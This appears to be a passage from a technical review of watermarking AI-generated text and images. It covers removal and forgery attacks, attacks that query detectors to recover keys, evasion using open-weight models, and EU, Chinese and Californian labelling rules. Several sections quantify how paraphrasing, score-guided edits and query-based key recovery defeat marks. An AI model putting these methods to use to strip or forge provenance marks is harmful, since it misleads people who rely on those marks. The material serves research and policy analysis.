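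This is consistent with the positive capacities that Cohen and Lapidoth found under squared-error limits. Their attacker has to stay near the marked recording, so the location of the permitted region depends on the message, and even a random point inside it carries some information about the message. For Zhang and colleagues' attacker, the permitted region is the set of good answers to the prompt, which is the same for every key. Limits on the number of edited words work like squared-error limits, since they also keep the attacker close to the marked version.

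The two theories agree once the squared-error limit is loose enough for the attacker to replace any recording with silence, because all the regions then overlap. Which theory fits depends on whether the attacker needs a particular work, like a film pirate, or any good one, like the student who needs an essay.

### Testing the walk

Zhang and colleagues tried their attack on three text marks, using 200-token continuations of news articles by Llama-2-7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant of it, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distribution-preserving mark. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the texts before and after on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average scores were between −0.07 and −0.09, slightly favoring the originals. The model that made the changes was much weaker than Llama-2-7B. When that weaker model continued the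 articles by itself, GPT-4 preferred Llama-2-7B's text in all 40 cases. The attack also weakened two image marks, with a small loss of quality.

These results are less complete than the averages suggest. A z-score of 1.645 corresponds to a false-positive rate of 5%, and the green-list average ended just below that score, so a detector with that threshold would probably still have flagged many of the texts. A detector that allows one false alarm in a million needs a z-score of about 4.75 and would have missed most of them. The quality scores cover only successful attacks, and no human readers checked them.

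*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both of the theorem's assumptions on a larger scale. Llama-3.1-70B generated 270 texts with three kinds of mark. The prompts ranged from "Write a 500-word story" to requests that fixed the characters, the setting and much of the plot. The attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps and used seven ways of changing a text, from editing single words to rewriting the whole document.

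To test whether the walks removed all trace of the original text, the researchers took two responses to the same prompt, used a walk to alter one of them, and asked a language model which response the altered text came from. If no trace remained, the model would have been right about half the time. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 98.84% of 4,555 tests. It gave inconsistent answers in the other 53, but two stronger models identified the correct original in those, so every altered text could still be traced to its source.

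This is strong evidence that the walks did not reach their long-run distribution, but much weaker evidence that the marks survived, because a text can lose its mark and still keep many signs of its origin. For example, after 500 replacements, each of one randomly chosen token, a 200-token green-list text with an initial z-score of 8.4 keeps about 16 of its original tokens. That is plenty for telling which of two texts it came from, but the z-score has dropped to about 0.7, well within the range of unmarked text. By the data-processing inequality, a walk whose output no longer depends on its starting text must also have lost the mark, but the reverse does not hold.

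An experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) shows the same gap in real text. After a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, paraphrased each marked text once, the detector found the mark in only 34.9% of the texts from one language model and 57.0% of those from another. Yet the paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.63 to their originals, on a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones score 1. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

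To test the assumption that attackers can judge quality, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human comparisons between altered texts and their originals. The best automatic judge, a version of GPT-4o they had trained on such comparisons, scored 77.4% on F1, which penalizes both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. When it approved a change, people agreed 74.5% of the time.

This judge required too many resources for long attacks, so the researchers guided the walks with a less demanding one that had an F1 score of 69.8%. The attacks removed the mark in 26.1% of cases, averaged over all combinations of mark and method. Ten volunteers reviewed 289 of the successful results and judged only 40.5% at least as good as the original. Counting only those lowers the average success rate to 10.5%.

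That is a serious objection to the idea that anyone can remove a mark with small changes, but the 10.5% probably understates the risk. It averages over methods that hardly ever work, while a real attacker would choose a good one. The best method for each mark succeeded 18%, 23% and 49% of the time after human review, though each figure is based on only about 20 reviewed texts. Readers who seldom call a tie would also reject nearly half of texts that were just as good as the original, so 40.5% is not as low as it looks. And an attack counted as successful only if the score fell to within two standard deviations of the average for unmarked text, whereas a detector with a very low false-positive rate would have missed more marks.

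Adaptive, the hardest of the three marks to remove, often damaged the text it was added to. Its outputs averaged 16 grammatical errors, compared with about 4 in unmarked text, although some of the errors came from texts that broke off mid-sentence. The cheaper judge still gave Adaptive's outputs a higher average score than the unmarked texts, which shows that such a judge can badly misjudge quality.

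Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can turn any good response into any other without passing through bad ones. *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* might both be good answers to a request for a story, but versions halfway between them would probably be bad. The good responses may therefore form separate groups. Each group is a class in Ai and He's formula, and a mark can survive in the choice of group. But most marks are in the wording, which an attacker can change while staying within the same group.

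### Better rewriters, unreliable judges

Instead of using the walk, an attacker with a good language model can have it rewrite the whole text. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' tests, repeated rewriting by an 8-billion-parameter model removed only 1% to 14% of the marks, depending on the type. Several newer tests found much larger losses. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports results for two marks on 200-token texts. Ai and He compared the green-list method with their own mark, which works with groups of similar tokens. The table gives the share of marked texts each detector still found, at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

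| Mark | Rewriting | Still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | Paraphrasing program DIPPER | 31–48% |
| Ai and He's mark | DIPPER | 54–59% |
| Mark in *WoE Wrote It?*, on two models | Qwen2.5-7B, once | 35% and 57% |
| Two marks in *OpenMarkX* | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 25% and 32% |
| The same two marks | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 12% and 17% |

Text length probably explains part of the difference, since 200 tokens hold much less evidence than the roughly 650 words that Harel-Canada and colleagues used. Some marks also survive more paraphrasing than others. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested marks that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. After three rounds of paraphrasing, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.87. That is far better than chance, but such a detector may catch few marked texts if its false-positive rate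 is kept very low.

These tests differ too much in their marks and texts to show a trend over time. Choi and colleagues' experiment is better for that, because five models rewrote programs with the same mark. The mark is robust against simpler changes such as renaming eight variables, after which the detector still read it correctly in 97.6% of programs. It survived rewriting by GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest and weakest of the five, in 32.8% of 250 programs. GPT-3.5-turbo had often left some variable names or expressions unchanged. Between 0% and 1.6% of the marks survived rewriting by the four newer models, which included the cheap GPT-4o-mini and two open models of about 30 billion parameters.

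Automatic judges have improved less clearly. They do well when the criteria are explicit and the difference is large. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), an open 32-billion-parameter model's choices matched people's on 97.5% of 2,830 pairs of answers, but people had given the better answers an average score of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. An attacker's judge has to detect much smaller differences. For research proposals, *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) found about 77% agreement on likely impact and 72% on originality, based on only 60 comparisons for each.

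Model judges also tend to favour machine writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's ratings of stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions. People saw little difference in quality between human and AI stories, while the model preferred the AI ones. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), model judges preferred academic paper sections written by GPT-5.6 or Opus 4.8 to those written by human experts in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. The preference reversed when the researchers tuned the judges' scoring criteria on expert writing, so tuning can correct at least part of the bias.

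*Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a universal quality judge for programs is impossible, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does what a prompt asks. This is a fair objection to the most general form of the theorem's assumption, but an attacker needs to check only one program and can run tests on it.

Weak judges therefore hinder a walk of hundreds of steps more than a single rewrite, because the attacker can read a single rewrite and check its quality directly. Without access to a detector, however, the attacker cannot tell whether the mark is gone, which matters for people who publish a lot. If each rewritten text still has a 12% chance of detection, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 gets flagged is 92%. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, 18% of innocent people with 20 texts would also have at least one flagged, so one flag proves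 little.

Some designers now limit their claims accordingly. *CORE-BREW* (2026) concedes that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most token-level marks, including its own, and aims for a mark that survives moderate edits. *DenMark* (2026) cites the impossibility theorem and tests its mark only against feasible rewrites that preserve meaning.

Better models also affect how well outputs can be marked. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) studied marks that a model adds by rephrasing a finished text. Larger models preserved the meaning better, but small and mid-sized ones produced stronger marks because their word choices had more entropy. A more capable model may also write longer outputs, which have more room for a mark. In Choi and colleagues' tests, programs by GPT-4.1 had space for 92 marked bits on average, compared with 52 for Llama-4 on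 the same problems.

Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to help attackers more than markers overall. Their argument is a thought experiment about a model that can follow any number of precise conditions, which models could not do reliably in 2023. A user could add conditions until only one good answer remained, leaving no room for a mark.

### When rewriting is easier than writing

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that removing a mark makes sense only for an attacker whose own tools are much weaker than the marked model. Anyone else could write a new answer with their own tools. This argument holds well for routine essays, product reviews and form letters. An open model that can rewrite such a text well can usually write one just as well, so the marked model adds little. A mark on such text mostly catches people who don't try to avoid it, and a stronger mark would mainly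 send the others to unmarked models.

The argument fails when an answer is hard to find but easy to restate, as with a mathematical proof, the cause of a software fault or the conclusions from a thousand pages of documents. A small model that could never find the proof may still be able to reword it step by step. Choi and colleagues' results suggest the same. When GPT-4o-mini restated existing solutions, the mark survived in only one of 250 programs. But Choi and colleagues don't report how many of the rewritten programs still worked.

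Fiction and other careful prose are at the opposite end, because much of their value is in the wording. A rewriter needs to be nearly as skilled as the original writer to preserve that value, and a less skilled one will tend to damage the text while removing the mark.

For hard technical work, the marker could try to hide the signal in the substance, such as the model's choice among several proofs. But a hard problem may have only a few good solutions. A choice among eight equally good proofs can carry only 3 bits, while a false-positive rate of one in a million requires about 20.

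## Attackers who can query the detector or hold the model

An attacker who can query a detector can check whether a rewritten text still carries its mark, and each result also reveals something about the key. Someone who runs the model on their own computer doesn't need the detector, because they control how the model selects words.

### What a detector's answers reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, and each answer can on average rule out at most half of those that remain, so finding the key takes at least about k answers. For a 128-bit key, 128 well-chosen queries could in principle be enough. Real queries reveal less because the attacker can usually predict the answer. If the less likely answer comes up once in a thousand queries, each answer supplies about 0.011 bits, and the minimum rises to about 11,000 queries.

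This count ignores computing time. A well-designed program derives its random numbers from the key in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse, even with enough answers to determine the key. But an attacker can remove the mark from one text without the key. For a 200-token green-list text, the attacker needs only a rough idea of which tokens are green, and even the full list is at most 200 bits. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested attackers who could see a detector's score. By choosing words according to that score, the attackers avoided the mark in essentially every text, with an average of 2.4 queries per token. They also made text from another model pass as marked 98% of the time, with about 3 queries per token.

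A detector that answers only yes or no helps an attacker much less. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compares several levels of access. The tests used a two-key version of the Gumbel method, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, and marked texts averaging 360 tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the public detector checked both keys.

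| What the detector returns | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing 10% of the text | Forging by rephrasing | Forging by changing 10% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no public detector) | 82.0 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yes or no | 92.9 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A score for every token | 99.5 | 97.8 | 6.2 | 48.3 |

Returning one p-value for the whole text is nearly as risky as returning every token's score, because the p-value changes whenever a word does. From a yes-or-no answer, an attacker mainly learns when to stop editing, which limits the damage to the text. It hardly helps a forger, since almost every draft gets a "no". Someone who submits unrelated texts until one passes by chance needs about 1,000 attempts at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, and about a million at a rate of one in a million. With a limit of 100 queries a day, the first takes about ten days and the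 second about 27 years.

Query limits help less against removal, because plain rephrasing already works most of the time. They also hinder honest users, such as a university with thousands of essays to check, and an attacker can get around them by opening more accounts.

Noisy answers slow the attacker too. If the detector answers wrongly at random 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so a 128-bit key takes at least 241 answers instead of 128. That delay isn't worth giving honest users one wrong answer in ten. The attacker could also cancel the noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer, unless the detector always gives the same answer for the same text.

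Pang and colleagues found a better version, which adds noise to the score. They calculate the noise from the text and a secret, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. On green-list text from Llama-2-7B, the success rate of forgery fell to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise hides the effect of a single word but rarely changes the verdict on a whole text. It helps less against removal, because an attacker who ends up choosing words almost at random still gradually removes the watermark. Attackers could also change several words between queries to make the differences in score larger than the noise, but this would take many more queries.

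Changing the key makes what an attacker has learned useless for new outputs. But published texts keep their old marks, so the detector must keep checking the old keys. A company that changes its key every week has 52 keys after a year. The detector then needs 5.7 more bits of evidence to keep the same false-positive rate, or about 20 more tokens at 0.28 bits each.

Using several keys at once makes the mark harder to forge but easier to remove. Pang and colleagues tested forgers who had studied 2.2 million tokens of marked text. The forgers succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three and almost never against more than seven. But an attacker who repeats a prompt under many keys can average out their effects, which removed the mark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with more than seven.

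### Hiding where the mark ends

For marks built on pseudorandom codes, *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) proves that Christ and Gunn's codes also withstand attackers who adapt their changes to codewords they have already seen, and it builds a stronger version that withstands attackers who can query the encoder and decoder. Both results assume that learning parity with noise is sufficiently hard. Both also measure an attack by the number of code bits flipped, but in an image some bits are much easier to flip than others.

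The image mark by Gunn, Zhao and Song, for example, stores its code in the signs of a diffusion model's starting numbers. Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, point out that a tiny change can reverse the sign of a number close to zero. The 16,384 starting numbers of Stable Diffusion 2.1, treated as one long vector, have a length of about 128. A change of length 2, aimed at the numbers closest to zero, reversed 4.9% of the signs, while white noise of the same length, which changes every number at random, reversed 0.5%. White noise needs a length of about 20, ten times as much, to reverse 5%. Lee and colleagues report that aiming the change reduces the length needed by a factor of up to 15. An attacker who cannot tell marked pictures from unmarked ones can therefore still remove the mark with a small change to the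 starting numbers.

Their defence is to apply a secret rotation to the whole vector, in its 16,384-dimensional space, after the code has set the signs. The detector reverses the rotation before reading the signs. Rotation preserves lengths and turns bell-curve noise into bell-curve noise, so the image generator works as before. But the signs the attacker sees now differ from those the detector checks. Whatever change the attacker picks, undoing the secret rotation points it in a random direction, so it does no more harm than white noise of the same length.

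The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Marked starting vectors look like ordinary noise to any efficient test, even after the attacker has seen many of them.
- The detector is "well-behaved", meaning that it accepts everything within a set distance of the codeword. Lee and colleagues describe a detector with a hidden exception that satisfies the other conditions and is still easy to defeat.
- The attacker never gets an answer from the detector.

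The theorem also applies to changes measured in the starting noise, not in the picture, so the secret rotation does not protect against edits such as the narrow crop that defeated this mark in the tests by Francati and colleagues.

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) drops the third assumption. Lee and Chang note that Google already lets the public check for its mark and that Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text marks. Some laws now call for public detection tools. Their attacker must submit a large batch of queries before seeing any answers, and receives the picture to attack only afterward.

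An attacker can reconstruct the secret rotation by statistically analyzing the detector's answers. For d starting numbers, this takes on the order of d² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is similar to the number of adjustable numbers in a d-dimensional rotation, which is d(d − 1)/2, or 134 million for Stable Diffusion 2.1. With 268 million queries, Lee and Chang recovered every axis of the rotation with a similarity above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing gives about 0.008. This took 23 hours on five graphics processors, using a detector they controlled. Through a service that allows each account 1,000 queries a day, it would take 735 years with one account but 27 days with 10,000. Because the rotation never changes, one success would expose every picture marked with it.

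Lee and Chang's replacement gives each picture a rotation of its own:

1. The program draws a fresh random number and encodes it in the signs of the first half of the vector.
2. That number and a secret key determine the signs of the second half. The number also determines a one-time rotation, which the program applies to that half.
3. A long-term secret rotation then mixes the two halves.
4. The detector reverses the long-term rotation, reads the random number, reverses the one-time rotation and checks the signs in the second half.

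Lee and Chang prove that an efficient attacker with batched access has at most a negligible advantage over white noise √2 times as long as the attacker's change. The factor of √2 arises because the attacker might work out which directions belong to which half and put the whole change into one half. The change then has twice the power per number in that half, the same as white noise √2 times as long spread over the full vector. They also show that the factor cannot be smaller.

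The first half must tolerate more sign errors than the second, by a margin of at least

√(ln d · ln ln d / d)

which is 3.7 percentage points for 16,384 numbers. Any undirected change strong enough to spoil the first half will then almost certainly spoil the second half too. The detector's answer therefore depends on a rotation that the program never uses again, and reveals almost nothing about the long-term one.

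In the experiments, the attack that had exposed the older rotation recovered nothing useful, with similarity of at most 0.01. With changes of length 30, targeted removal and white noise each succeeded on 8% of 100 pictures. With a 512-bit message, the rates were 19% and 17%, a difference that chance could easily explain. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the detector still found 93% of the marks and read 91% of the messages. Marking a picture took 0.1 seconds, while generating one took 2.5 seconds, and marking had no clear effect on image quality.

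The guarantee does not cover an attacker who adapts each query to earlier answers. Lee and Chang expect that such an attacker could recover the long-term rotation, again with at least about d² queries, and suggest rate limits to make this harder in practice. Proving security against adaptive queries would probably require a scheme with no long-term rotation.

### Forged marks and public keys

A forger wants content to carry a company's mark even though the company's model didn't produce it. Robust marks make this easier because they are designed to survive small edits, and a small edit can reverse the meaning of a text. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 make marked passages false by changing fewer than three words. About 94% of the altered passages still had a z-score above 4, and in a sample of 100, 92 were fluent and wrong.

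Dilution has a similar effect. If someone adds 600 tokens (words or word fragments) of their own to a 200-token green-list text with a z-score of 8.4, the combined text still scores about 4.2. A positive result therefore shows that a document contains a good deal of marked text, but not that the model wrote any particular sentence.

False-positive guarantees usually cover only people who write without knowledge of the key or of marked text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) defines a stronger property, unforgeability, which means that an efficient attacker who has collected marked outputs and can use the detector cannot produce flagged text that is far from all of them. The definition has to permit small edits because otherwise no mark could be both robust and unforgeable.

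Digital signatures are the standard tool against forgery. The owner of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot sign a different message. A mark built this way lets an outsider run the detector without trusting the company or sending it a private document. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a signature in text as follows:

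1. The model writes a first block of tokens in the usual way.
2. The program calculates a short fingerprint of the block, signs it, adds error correction and disguises the result as random bits.
3. The model continues in short stretches. The program redraws each stretch until its own fingerprint matches the next bit.

Changing one word in the first block changes its fingerprint, and the signature no longer fits. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) traces this weakness to the fragility of digital signatures themselves. The mark is guaranteed to survive only if a long enough passage stays completely intact. Cohen and colleagues give the required length as

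2ℓ(1 + s)

tokens, where ℓ is the number of tokens in a stretch and s the number of bits in the signature. With eight tokens per stretch and a 384-bit signature, for example, this comes to 6,160 tokens, or roughly 4,600 words without a single change.

Lin and colleagues loosen this requirement. They sign a fingerprint that lets the detector count how many bits of a block have changed, and each block of text carries the signature of the block before it. The detector accepts a block if the signature is valid and the number of changes is below a limit. The mark tolerates a fixed share of substitutions when the detection key is secret, but with a public key that share shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. Lin and colleagues do not prove that either version withstands inserted or deleted words.

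A forger can still insert a false word within the permitted limit, so Lin and colleagues also let the detector recover the original wording so that readers can see what changed. In a dispute over a defamatory sentence, that would be more useful than a verdict alone.

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) describe two public watermarks for images. The first hides a signature in the lowest bit of each colour value. Nobody can forge it, but ordinary compression destroys it. The second, designed to be robust, uses a neural network to summarise what the picture looks like, signs the summary, and hides the summary and signature in the picture. They prove that this works if nobody can find two different pictures with matching summaries. Attackers can force today's networks to produce such matches, so the design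 is not yet practical.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that does not depend on signatures. The program marks each token with one of two keys, chosen at random. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. Someone who edits a text to get a particular result from the public detector changes the public score more than the private one. In unedited text, the two scores differ only by chance, so a large gap is evidence of tampering.

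In tests, forgers could see every token's public score and tried to keep the gap small. By changing words, they fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time and got past both of the company's private tests up to 44.7% of the time. By rephrasing, they got past the private tests at most 5.9% of the time. That is too often for a mark to serve as proof of authorship, although a detector that answers only yes or no would give forgers far less information. Publishing half of the mark also weakens public detection. The public detector cannot identify which tokens used its key, so its average signal per token is about half as strong, and it needs roughly four times as much text for the same z-score.

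### Whoever holds the weights

All these defences assume that the company runs the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Most text marks come from the program that draws each token from the model's probabilities, not from the weights, so a user can avoid them by running the model with an ordinary sampling program. The key then has no influence on the output, so no detector can help. Seed-based image marks have the same weakness, because whoever runs the generator also supplies its starting noise.

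A developer who wants to mark an open model therefore has to build the mark into the weights. OpenStamp does this in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The developer prepares a fixed set of green lists and adds a matrix to this layer. At each step, the internal state determines how much weight each list gets, and the matrix shifts the token scores accordingly. The matrix is "low-rank" because every shift it makes is a combination of this limited number of lists. Ordinary sampling then produces marked text.

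The detector compares the marked model with the unmarked original, which the developer keeps private. It sums log(q/p) over all tokens in the text, where q and p are each token's probabilities under the marked and unmarked models. For text from the unmarked model, the total exceeds log 100 at most 1% of the time.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, calculate how much of this evidence can disappear when someone modifies the marked model. They describe a modification by its span R, the difference between the largest and smallest amounts by which it shifts any token's score. If the tokens are sorted from least to most evidence of the mark, the lowest possible average evidence at one step is the minimum over j of

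(k + (e^R − 1)C_j) / (1 + (e^R − 1)Q_j)

Here k is the average evidence before the modification, Q_j is the total probability of the first j tokens, and C_j is their contribution to k. In the worst case, the modification raises the scores of the tokens that carry the least evidence by R and leaves the others unchanged. The formula is exact, so some modification always reaches this minimum at that step.

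In the earlier example, where the mark makes 80% of tokens green instead of 50%, the average evidence is 0.193 nats per token. A modification with a span of 0.39 can halve it, and one with a span of 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of a red token, can reduce it to zero. In real models, Shekhar and colleagues found that an average span of 0.36 to 0.44 was enough to halve the evidence in the worst case.

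Actual modifications had much larger average spans, from 1.07 to 10.42, but most did little harm to the mark because they did not target it. The table gives the percentage of marked 64-token texts that the detector identified.

| Change to the marked model | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 85.4 |
| Storing the weights with 8-bit precision | 94.8 | 86.0 |
| Setting 30% of the weights to zero | 90.8 | 85.6 |
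| 500 steps of further training | 28.8 | 11.6 |

The further training used ordinary web text, left the marked layer untouched and was not designed to remove the mark. It also made the models slightly better at predicting the test passages. Routine customisation can therefore hide most of the mark from this detector. Some signal remained, with AUCs of 0.975 and 0.930, so a lower threshold would catch more marked texts but also cause more false alarms. The detector flagged none of the 500 unmarked texts from each model.

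The direction of a modification matters more than its size. To a first approximation, the average evidence changes by the covariance between the modification's score shifts and the mark's score shifts. For the retrained Llama model, the predicted loss was 0.216 nats per token and the measured loss was 0.211. The covariance explains the damage after the fact, but it does not guarantee that a mark will survive the next modification. Shekhar and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the miss rate for whole texts, but it was 100% in all eight cases they tested, so it rules nothing out.

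Other methods, such as GaussMark and WAPITI, also embed signals in weights. None of them can affect someone who picks a different model. Many open-weight models carry no mark, and developers cannot add one to copies that people have already downloaded. Someone using such a model can produce unmarked output without a key, a detector or any editing.

Users who switch to an open-weight model to avoid a closed model's mark now lose little quality for most purposes, because the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. The mark is hard to avoid by switching only for work that open models cannot yet do, and they will be able to do much of that work in the following months.

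## What laws and companies now expect marks to do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. Outputs must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

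The deadline for systems already on the market to comply passed on 2 December 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### What the four adjectives mean

In guidelines published on 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains the four requirements:

- An effective solution lets people distinguish the system's output from other content.
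- A reliable one does this accurately for unaltered content of every kind that the system produces.
- A robust one still does it after "both common alterations and adversarial attacks".
- An interoperable one works across different companies and marking methods.

Deliberate removal is therefore within the scope of the law. But a provider does not have to use a solution that nobody has developed yet, and "state of the art" need not include research that is still experimental. So the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't put every chatbot provider in breach. How much removal a mark must survive depends on what regulators accept as feasible, and providers have to update their methods as the technology improves. The guidelines are not binding. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

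A mark has to show only that AI generated or altered the content. The European Commission states that providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. Nor does the mark have to alert anyone. The law requires providers to inform people by the time of their first exposure to the content, but for hidden marks the Commission takes this to mean the moment when somebody decides to check. (Organisations that publish deepfakes have a separate duty to label them visibly.)

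The guidelines also exempt source code, single words, image captions and messages that pass only between machines, which include some of the carriers with the least room for a mark. Text that an AI agent writes for people needs a mark, but the agent's web requests and browser actions do not. EU law thus gives companies no reason to adopt the behavioural marks that researchers have tested in simulated homes and shops.

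### Two layers, and one for plain text

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns these general terms into specific measures. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. The European Commission has confirmed that signatories can use it to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must convince national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

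For audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs, signatories must use at least two layers of marking. The first is digitally signed metadata, which records that the content is AI-generated or altered. The second is a hidden watermark, which can survive when someone strips the metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that now fits the description of the first layer. Companies may also keep fingerprints or logs of outputs, but these are not enough on their own.

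Text copied from a chat window has no metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this length because current methods reach "at least a basic level of reliability" there, and they expect the threshold to fall.

Experiments such as those by Kirchenbauer and colleagues support the figure of two hundred tokens for ordinary unedited prose. But a token count does not measure entropy, so a text well over the threshold can still have almost no room for a mark if the model is reproducing it from memory. Two hundred tokens is also often too few once someone edits the text. In *OpenMarkX*, a single paraphrase hid the mark in most texts of this length.

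### Tests without a pass mark

The Code divides the damage a mark may meet into routine processing and malicious behaviour. Routine processing comes in three kinds:

- Changes that leave everything in place, such as compression, added noise or swapping a word for a synonym.
- Changes that move things, such as cropping, rotation, shifting the pitch, deleting characters, paraphrasing or translating a text into another language and back.
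- Passing through the physical world, as when someone prints and scans a page or records a loudspeaker.

This list is demanding because pitch changes and narrow crops have each defeated marks that withstood other edits. It also includes paraphrasing as routine processing, even though paraphrasing is the main way to remove a text mark on purpose.

But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples and report how accuracy changes with the length and type of content. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may use their own, and authorities can review the results. One company could therefore test its mark against a weak paraphrasing program from 2023 and another against a current model, and their scores would not be comparable, as Choi and colleagues' comparison of older and newer rewriters shows.

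For malicious behaviour, signatories choose which threats are plausible and assess how well the mark withstands copying, removal, regeneration and modification. Bontcheva and colleagues define success as the ability to verify "marking integrity", meaning whether someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. That definition suits forgery better than removal, because a detector can show that a signature no longer matches a text but has nothing to examine once the mark is completely removed. The Code lists removal among the attacks to test and requires companies to report the same types of error rate as for unaltered content, so a high miss rate should at least appear in their records.

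### Who gets to run the detector

Signatories must provide a free way to check for their marks, as a published specification, software or an online service. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the service is expensive to run. The general public must be able to check any content it may see.

As an exception, a company can restrict the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified experts such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results may be misleading. Restricting access also makes attacks somewhat harder, because even a yes-or-no answer from the detector helps people who remove marks by rephrasing the text.

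Image and audio detectors get no such exception, so their designers have to assume that attackers can query them. The Code encourages limits on the number of requests, but guarantees unlimited free requests to media, researchers, schools and civil society organisations, among others. A daily limit would greatly slow an attack like Lee and Chang's, which needs hundreds of millions of queries. Someone with an unlimited account would avoid that delay unless the company noticed the pattern and stopped it as abuse.

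The European Commission would ideally like detectors to run on people's own devices, without contacting the company. For a mark with a secret key, that means giving every user a program that contains the key or something equivalent. An attacker could query the program without limit and might extract enough to forge marks. The public-key designs of Fairoze and colleagues would avoid this problem, but so far they are either fragile or open to forgery.

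A person who finds a suspicious picture also has to know which company's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, or add a "signpost", a second mark that anyone can read and that identifies the detector to use. Identifying one of 103 companies takes only 7 bits. Without a signpost, a checker might have to try all their detectors. If each of the 103 detectors wrongly flags one in a thousand unmarked texts, and the errors are independent, about 10% of human-written texts would get at least one false match.

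### Open weights

Article 50 also covers AI systems with open-source licences. However, DLA Piper notes that it does not directly cover suppliers of components, such as a model that is not a complete AI system. The Commission only encourages these suppliers to make compliance easier for others. A company that publishes only a model's weights may therefore have no duty to mark anything, but the duty does apply to a company that builds an app on them.

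The Code encourages model developers to build watermarking into their models but does not require it. Signatories normally have to prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source systems they only have to say in the documentation that the marks should be left in place. All signatories promise not to sell or advertise tools for getting around marks, but an ordinary sampling program, which has many other uses, is enough to avoid most text marks on an open model.

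### Must a mark name anyone?

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than EU law. Besides visible labels, they require a hidden label in the file's metadata that contains the provider's name or code and a number for the item. They encourage but do not require watermarks in the content itself. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, so responsibility for keeping labels intact does not rest only with providers. A user can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then record the user's identity in a log, rather than in the mark, and keep that log for at least six months.

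The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires the most detail. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the Act's main duties took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's, for publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Each image, video or recording must carry a "latent disclosure". According to Mayer Brown (2025), this must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Providers must offer a free public detection tool, which must not reveal personal information found in the content.

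The table compares what a hidden mark or metadata label must convey under each set of rules.

| Information | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI made or altered the content | Required | Required | Required |
| Provider | Encouraged | Required, as a name or code | Required |
| System | Encouraged | Not required | Required, with its version |
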